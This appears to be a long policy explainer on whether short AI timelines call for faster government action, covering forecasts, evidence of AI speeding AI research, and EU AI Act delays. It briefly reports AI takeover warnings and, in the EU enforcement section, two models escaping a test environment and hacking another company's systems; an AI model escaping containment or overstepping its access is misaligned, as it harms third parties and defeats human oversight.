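# Do short AI timelines require faster policy? The case for acting before 2030 and the case against urgency

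## What is the argument for acting before 2030?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has recently advanced faster than governments usually make law. Some forecasters think AI that can transform the economy or surpass human experts could exist before the end of 2030, and many of them conclude that governments must act much sooner than usual. Others doubt the dates, expect society to adopt the technology slowly whenever it arrives, or think hurried rules do more damage than late ones.

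In *Before AGI arrives*, a policy brief for the European University Institute, Sucha (2025) argues that democracies have a window from 2025 to 2030 to set up effective governance of AI, and that missing it risks a permanent loss of democratic power and irreversible safety risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for governments with contributions from over 100 experts, also describes the risk of acting too early (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects comes in slowly. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed. Both risks are real, so most of the dispute is about which mistake is worse for a particular measure.

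### What the terms mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable human, but forecasters define the threshold differently. *The geopolitics of AGI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses the term for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system could meet the first definition but not the second, so two people who predict different years for AGI may disagree only about what the term means.

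Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI and superintelligence to stages of a hike up a mountain whose peak stands above the clouds. Hikers at the bottom can plan for when they will be inside the cloud (AGI) and later above it (superintelligence), even though none of them could name the exact step at which they enter it. Likewise, the two concepts are useful while AGI is far off but much less useful when it is near.

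Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Defining it by its effects rather than its abilities suits policy better, because a very capable system could exist for some time before it transformed anything. Ord suggests a few possible signs of transformative AI, such as AI having made half of all people permanently unemployable or having doubled the world's rate of technological progress.

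Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that builds their more capable successors. If that loop drives a rapid rise in capability, the result is an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later described a single program that rewrites its own code until it has surpassed everyone else. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord describes a more gradual process in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together, and AI takes over the coding and the simple experiments first. But coding may not be the bottleneck. Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and if AI stays weak at that, the loop will run slowly. Its speed matters to governments because it determines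 how much warning they would get.

### Why a timeline is not a date

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will exist, and short timelines are forecasts that put a large share of the probability before the end of 2030. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 35% by the end of 2030, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2055, with the remaining 20% left for later years or never. The most likely single year might be 2029, but the median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, is 2036. A journalist could accurately report either year, though a minister would plan quite differently for 2029 than for 2036. Most such forecasts have an early peak and a long tail, because AI cannot arrive before today but can be late by any amount.

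Ord warns of two errors that officials make once they accept that timelines are uncertain. One is to pick whichever year in the credible range is convenient. A mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not carry on as usual just because experts also think it might not erupt. The other error is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord thinks it probably won't clear until events are already under way, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

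The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former board member of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, traced the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (April 2025). Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and argued that preparations should start at once because they could take that long. People with "long" timelines answered that nothing pointed to very advanced AI in, say, the next 30 years, and that governments should attend to bias, surveillance and poor working conditions instead. Toner recalls that as late as 2016, one writer spent 8,500 words defending a mere 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By the time of the essay, as Ord notes in summarising it, many of the people who held out for long timelines were themselves speaking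 of 10 or 20 years, which used to count as short.

This helps the case for action, though less than it may seem to. If a treaty or a new regulator takes a decade to build, even someone with today's "long" timelines has a reason to begin now. But 15 years is also ample time for ordinary lawmaking, including consultation and revision. Toner's observation therefore supports starting soon, but not skipping steps. It is also unclear how widely timelines have shortened. One commenter on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the change had happened mainly in tech circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them.

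### The argument in five premises

Advocates of urgency rarely write their argument out in full. Put together from its various defenders, it runs like this:

1. There is a substantial chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030.
2. Transformative AI could bring severe or irreversible harm.
3. The measures that would reduce the harm have long lead times: years pass between the decision to adopt them and the day they work.
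4. Some options vanish if governments wait.
5. Acting early costs less than acting late.

Therefore governments should act now, and faster than they normally do.

The conclusion depends on long lead times and disappearing options as well as the first two premises. A government that could put good measures in place within a month, and could still choose any of them in 2030, would do best to watch and wait, however dangerous the technology.

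The premise about 2030 is only that advanced AI has a substantial chance of arriving by then, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same comparison, writing that it is too late to insure a house once smoke is creeping under the kitchen door. The objection is that nobody has a proven method for predicting when a technology that has never existed will arrive, so a government cannot tell a 30% chance from a 3% one.

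The harms Bengio and colleagues discuss are AI's use in cyberattacks and in making biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a danger that exists even if AI systems obey people. A small group of people could use AI to seize a country or a company, and once they also controlled the more powerful AI that came later, nobody else could use it to remove them. Critics reply that there is a large gap between what AI can do in a laboratory and its effect in the world, and that a society that adopts AI slowly will have time to notice and correct harms.

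Part of the case for acting before 2030 is that policy and leadership take years to change. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives hold their posts for years, so whoever is in charge at the critical moment may well have taken office long before it. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* contrasts rules that take years to implement with a technology that changes within months. Sceptics answer that a government facing an evident emergency can do in weeks what normally takes years.

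A subtler objection is that most of the work should wait, because superintelligent AI, if it is safe, will do it better. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, a manual search for new drugs begun today will soon look like wasted effort. But they argue that waiting doesn't make sense for problems that arrive before superintelligence, or for solutions that are available only before it. One such solution is a binding agreement between the United States and China to share the gains. Each would prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of it, so both might sign while neither knows which will lead, but a country that had already won would have no reason to.

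That bargain is one option that disappears with delay, and Barnett (2026) describes another in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other states may be unable to verify that every copy is gone, even if it is. Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal argue in *AGI and Democracy* that a public that does not shape the pursuit of AGI now may not get the chance later. The argument for acting early is weakened by the fact, which Barnett admits, that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. Barnett takes this uncertainty as a reason to move early, but the objection is that a deadline nobody can locate would justify any measure at any time.

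The claim about cost has the weakest support. *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), presents it almost as common sense that adjusting policy now is easier than scrambling afterwards. Barnett calls the costs of early measures relatively small but puts no figure on them. The other half of the evidence dilemma counts against the claim, since rules that legislators write before they understand the problem may miss it and then prove hard to remove. Even CFG, which favors urgency, warns that the European Union's AI Act risks being premature and could lock institutions into a course that does not fit how AI develops.

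### What "accelerated action" includes

People who say governments should move faster have very different measures in mind, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one proposal. The measures fall into three groups, based on how much they cost and how easily a government can reverse them.

Visibility measures let a government see what is happening in AI development. They include requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, legally protecting employees who blow the whistle, hiring AI experts into government, and tracking the specialised chips used to train frontier models. These measures require salaries and paperwork, and a legislature can repeal them with few lasting effects. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a list of policies meant to work across different AI futures, also includes hiring AI experts. Chip tracking fits this category less well than the other measures.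 A register of existing stockpiles is cheap, but Barnett also wants new chips to work only if they securely attest to their location, as well as limits on direct sales to small buyers, and both of these would change the chip market.

Release controls require firms to have a model tested before release, or to hold a licence before they train or sell one. In *Import AI 405* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called mandatory third-party testing "extremely costly" because it adds friction to development and invites a political backlash. He therefore placed it among the steps a government would regret if AI turned out to be slow to arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more favourable and consider mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities sensible on its own terms, though they say it probably needs international agreement, since otherwise countries that decline to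 test would gain an advantage. A parliament can repeal a licensing law, but by then an agency will be administering it and the firms that hold licences will have a reason to keep it.

A halt stops AI development itself, either for a time (a pause) or until some distant condition is met (a ban on superintelligence). According to Barnett, a serious halt would require states to outlaw training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let rivals verify compliance. The drawbacks are enormous. The world would lose the medicine and growth that better AI would have brought, and great powers would have to accept a degree of inspection they seldom allow. Contrary to the usual view, supporters argue that a halt is the more reversible choice, because a government can lift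 a ban but nobody can reliably delete a dangerous model once it exists.

Rough arithmetic shows how a person can consistently want one group of measures early and not another. Let *p* be the chance of transformative AI by 2030, *B* the harm that an early measure would prevent in that case, and *C* the loss from adopting it early. Acting early is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reporting rule would cause a loss of 1 unit and prevent 50 units of harm, while a halt would cause a loss of 400 and prevent 1,000. The rule is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 2%, and the halt if it exceeds 40%, so someone who puts the chance at 15% should support the rule now and oppose the halt. If the halt would instead prevent 10,000 units of harm, its threshold falls to 4% and the same person should support both. Two people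 who agree about the date can therefore reach different conclusions about a halt if they disagree about how bad the worst outcome is and whether a halt would avert it.

Toner, for example, argued in the essay on timelines that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring. Four days later, Toner's newsletter *Rising Tide* carried a post against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of most hands. Toner thought it more realistic and less authoritarian to use the time before such capabilities spread to help society adapt.

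The groups overlap somewhat, however. Clark asked whether measures that make sense on any timeline would be enough if powerful AI came within a year or two, and answered "almost certainly not". Anyone who expects AI that soon but supports only those measures has to accept that they will probably be inadequate. Barnett observes that steering or slowing AI requires largely the same machinery as halting it, and recommends chip tracking precisely because it keeps a halt possible. A government that regards a halt as a disaster may see keeping that option open as a serious drawback.

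## How soon do forecasters expect transformative AI?

The case for urgency assumes a substantial chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030. In late 2026, several well-known forecasters expected AI to take over AI research during 2027, while others expected the full automation of work around 2040 or in the next century. These forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events.

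Hardly anyone forecasts transformative AI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, distinguishes between when an AI system first has some ability, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products and workplaces, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the ability and economists the change in the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Most of the dates in this debate are for abilities, so transformative AI would come later, by however long adoption takes.

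### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest method is to ask experts. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. For the full automation of labor, however, the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation requires deployment as well as ability, but they also list the gap among the effects of wording. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. The researchers probably have no firm view of the date if their answers differ by 69 years depending on the question. They also answered before most of the progress that has since changed other forecasters' minds.

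Prediction platforms pool the forecasts of many people and score them for accuracy. On Metaculus, one of the largest, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions. But a platform needs a definition of AGI that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues think such definitions make the target narrower and easier to reach, which leads to earlier forecasts.

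Other forecasters use models of computing power to predict when transformative AI will arrive. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to match the human brain and when developers would have that much, and got a median of about 2050. Analysts who put newer data into such models get dates around 2030. The main weakness of these models is that they rely on estimates of the brain's computing power, which differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in the estimate can move the predicted date by decades.

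Other forecasts extrapolate trends in AI capabilities, without reference to the brain. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. The pace seems to have quickened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting a doubling about every four months, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026).

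Small differences in the doubling time change the forecast a lot. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, could handle tasks of nearly five hours. A working month of 160 hours is about 32 times as long, or five doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks around October 2028, and at four months per doubling, around July 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it a huge weakness of this kind of extrapolation that nobody knows which task length, if any, would let a company do without its programmers.

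The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests of AI models into one scale. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. That November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The index is easy to extrapolate, but nobody has shown which score would amount to AGI.

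Since 2020, forecasts from surveys, forecasting platforms and computing models have all moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues consider that shift a robust signal but any specific year a weak one, because nobody can have a track record of predicting an event that has never happened. They also warn that forecasters share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes, which makes the agreement among methods weaker evidence. Language models drafted most of their review, and the human researchers checked and revised it.

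### *AI 2027* and its revisions

A scenario is a detailed story about one possible future. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It runs from the AI systems of that time to automated AI research and superhuman AI, then splits into one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution had.

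Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year at publication and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. According to Sarma and colleagues, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 around that time.

In August 2026 the group improved its methods, and its forecasts moved slightly earlier. Its preferred method was now to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. This method takes the speed-up minus one, estimates how quickly that number doubles, and carries the trend forward. For example, if AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast, successive doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher"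 would exist before 2029. The group uses this term for roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI.

Less than three months later, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their main reason was a METR report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put progress five months ahead of the original scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

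They checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher by late 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These checks overlap a lot because most rely on Anthropic data. They also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

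*AI 2027* looked too fast to its own writers at the end of 2025 and too slow a year later. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a government that had set its legislative calendar by this group's central date would have rewritten it twice in about a year.

### Who changed their minds in November 2026

METR's report and a run of AI successes in mathematics led other people to shorten their timelines too, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

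Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He also said in a podcast with Patel that a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). These are warnings about a disaster rather than forecasts of when AI will gain a particular ability, and "high risk" could mean 10% or 60%.

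Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who shares much of this alarm, thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave his forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27. Erdil put about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, compared with Patel's 2030. Although Erdil is on the side that argues for patience, a 20% chance within about two years is very high for an event of this size.

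Companies also announce dates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes the aim of building, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. This is a target rather than a forecast, and a company may set targets for its own reasons.

| Who | What they expect | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably during 2027 |
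| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030, no probability given |
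| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own criteria | 50% by about 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |

### Does AI already speed up AI research?

The shortest forecasts assume that recursive self-improvement has begun. Anthropic's figures from June 2026 were an early sign of this. Goldstein reports that the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. But if coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's output. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in September, when it reported that its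 researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments but that overall progress would probably not speed up as much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study so far. A small team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

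*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, does not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which research often lacks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the crucial step of attributing the speedup to AI.

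The economist Karthik Tadepalli initially endorsed METR's findings but later disputed the conclusions people were drawing from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but not the computing power researchers use for experiments. A company would naturally give its researchers more of this computing power as they became more productive. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, one model implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI.

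Tadepalli also doubts employees' reports of how much AI helps them. In informal polls at Anthropic, some reported working 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up frontier models, which seems absurd. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. That implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

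There are good reasons to distrust such self-reports. In a 2025 METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) had itself criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

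Estimates of how much AI speeds up progress at the leading companies therefore range from a little over 1.1 to about 1.7 times the old rate. At 1.1, a year brings about 13 months of progress at the old rate, a difference that would be hard to notice. At 1.7, it brings about 20 months, and better AI could then raise the figure further.

Ord's worry that AI may be weak at choosing experiments also looks like a weaker reason to expect long timelines than it did. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight tasks are a small sample, and doing well on a set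 problem is easier than deciding which problems a laboratory should work on. Still, the result is direct evidence against a bottleneck that many sceptics had expected.

OpenAI's figures from November are more uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents completed without help 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs its models. OpenAI said humans were still central to the work.

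Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code by October, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model was above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment. Then, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

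Perhaps things changed within weeks, or perhaps Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely for any help from AI. The October findings deserve more weight than a remark in an interview because they include measurements. But the remark does weaken an argument Tadepalli made a week earlier, that if Google DeepMind could catch up with its rivals despite weaker internal models, help from AI could not be deciding the race.

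The evidence makes it very likely that AI is speeding up parts of AI research, and fairly likely that Anthropic is progressing faster than it used to. It does not establish that AI is the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress, or that other companies are seeing the same effect. Even if they are, AI that is superhuman at AI research might not quickly become superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines expect the delay at this step, which METR did not study, because data from other fields may be slow to collect.

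### Have forecasters exaggerated?

Vague definitions make some forecasts sound stronger than they are. Mowshowitz counts an AI that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, while Tadepalli reserves the word for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, but the term could have either meaning. A government should ask which ability a forecaster means, and whether the date is a median, a most likely year or the earliest plausible one.

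Incentives are harder to assess. Companies that sell AI benefit when investors believe it will soon be powerful. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms spending the most on AI also make the boldest claims about timelines, so their spending is not independent evidence for those claims. Short timelines may also be convenient for people who campaign for a pause, and Lifland and colleagues concluded from their new forecast that slowing down was incredibly urgent.

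But companies can also have reasons to play down their progress, such as avoiding regulation or their own safety rules. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

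Past predictions are the best test of whether forecasters exaggerate, and many famous ones expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent forecasts, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The other three misses were predictions for the end of 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would outsmart every human, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that it would join the workforce. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

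Five predictions are a small sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which tend to be the boldest. It also gives near misses and large misses the same grade. For example, Amodei's forecast about code was wrong, but by mid-2026 AI was writing 80% of the code at his own company.

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a broader set of forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and so did Todd. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months.

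None of this shows that anyone can predict AGI. Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, and a forecaster who is good at predicting next year's test scores may be poor at predicting when AI will do every kind of intellectual work. Longer-range forecasts have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from those of amateurs, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. So the charge of exaggeration is fair against some executives' dates, but over the past two years forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it.

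### What a policymaker can assume

Policymakers should not simply side with the majority of forecasters, because many of those who shortened their timelines in November 2026 did so after reading the same METR report. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, they will all be wrong. Policymakers also should not treat Erdil's 20% as the lowest reasonable number, because some researchers, including Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think that today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence without new methods.

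A probability close to zero is still hard to defend. A policymaker who held that view would have to be confident that the recent acceleration will stop, that AI's progress at research tasks will not carry over to real research, and that forecasters on both sides of the debate are badly wrong. Treating 2027 as settled would be just as rash. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than the shortest plausible timelines allow, or if it has no fallback for a longer wait.

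In the earlier example with invented numbers, a reporting rule was worth adopting if the chance of transformative AI by 2030 exceeded 2%, and a halt if it exceeded 40%. A policymaker who accepts Erdil's 20% for superhuman AI before 2029, but thinks such AI would have only an even chance of transforming the economy by the end of 2030, would arrive at 10%. That is well above the threshold for the reporting rule and well below the one for the halt. Someone who accepts the upper end of Lifland and colleagues' range could support both. But halving the probability to allow for slow adoption makes sense only for harms that depend on adoption, and an AI system that escaped human control inside a laboratory could cause harm before anyone adopted it.

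## Can governments act within a few years?

A government that takes the chance of transformative AI by 2030 seriously has to consider how long each measure would take to work. If a measure takes *L* years to work and the danger may come in *T* years, the government has *T* minus *L* years left to decide. For example, if the danger is four years away, a government can put off a one-year measure for three years, but it is already a year late for a measure that takes five. Nobody knows *T*, but for any value of *T*, the government has to start slower measures earlier.

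Lead time includes more than the time a bill spends in parliament. Officials have to draft a proposal, and legislators have to agree on it. Technical experts then write standards for how companies should comply, and agencies hire people to check that they do. Many laws also give companies a grace period, and the proposed SAFE AI Act has an 18-month delay. Opponents may persuade a court to suspend the law. Some of these stages overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total, but a delay in one often delays the rest.

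### Five years for the EU AI Act

In October 2020, the leaders of EU member states asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for a clear definition of high-risk AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, settled its negotiating position in December 2022. The European Parliament settled its own in June 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The two reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

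Enforcement took two more years. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, applied from August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them for the first year, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Since 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal, the office has been able to demand documents, test models and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

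*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The EU already had rules for such models, but the Commission could not enforce them until August.

One benefit of the slow passage was that legislators had time to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission's original text had no separate rules for them, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council settled its position. A law passed within a year would have lacked the provisions that now matter most for frontier AI.

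Technical standards have been slower than the legislation. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a committee on AI in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards, due by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when companies were due to comply. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, attributed the delay to the technical complexity of the work, the need for consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

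In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, giving the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and agreeing to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the target. The Commission must then review each standard before companies can rely on it to show compliance.

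Those standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the duties for these systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Most of the duties will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028, more than seven years after the Act was proposed. For general-purpose models, the EU used a quicker instrument, a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. The Commission published it in July 2025, ten weeks late but less than a year after the Act entered into force.

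Staffing has lagged too. Member states had until August 2025 to name a contact point and the national authorities that would supervise AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries. The unit that evaluates frontier models for the AI Office had 36 people when its powers began.

The EU was much faster at changing the dates. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk duties, in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it moved, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment took less than nine months, although CFG had warned that the AI Act would be difficult to amend.

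Giving companies more time is easier than giving them new duties, but the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's powers and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Few people would defend such systems, so the ban is a poor guide to how quickly the EU could, say, license frontier models. It does show that legislators can add a rule to an existing law much faster than they can write a new one.

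*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, December 2025) draws on a mid-2024 survey of 29 European AI experts, mostly academics, policymakers and think-tank staff. One expert pointed out that the Act took several years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and premature. A law can be both slow and rushed if it spends years waiting for institutions to settle their positions and its newest provisions are then written in a hurry at the end.

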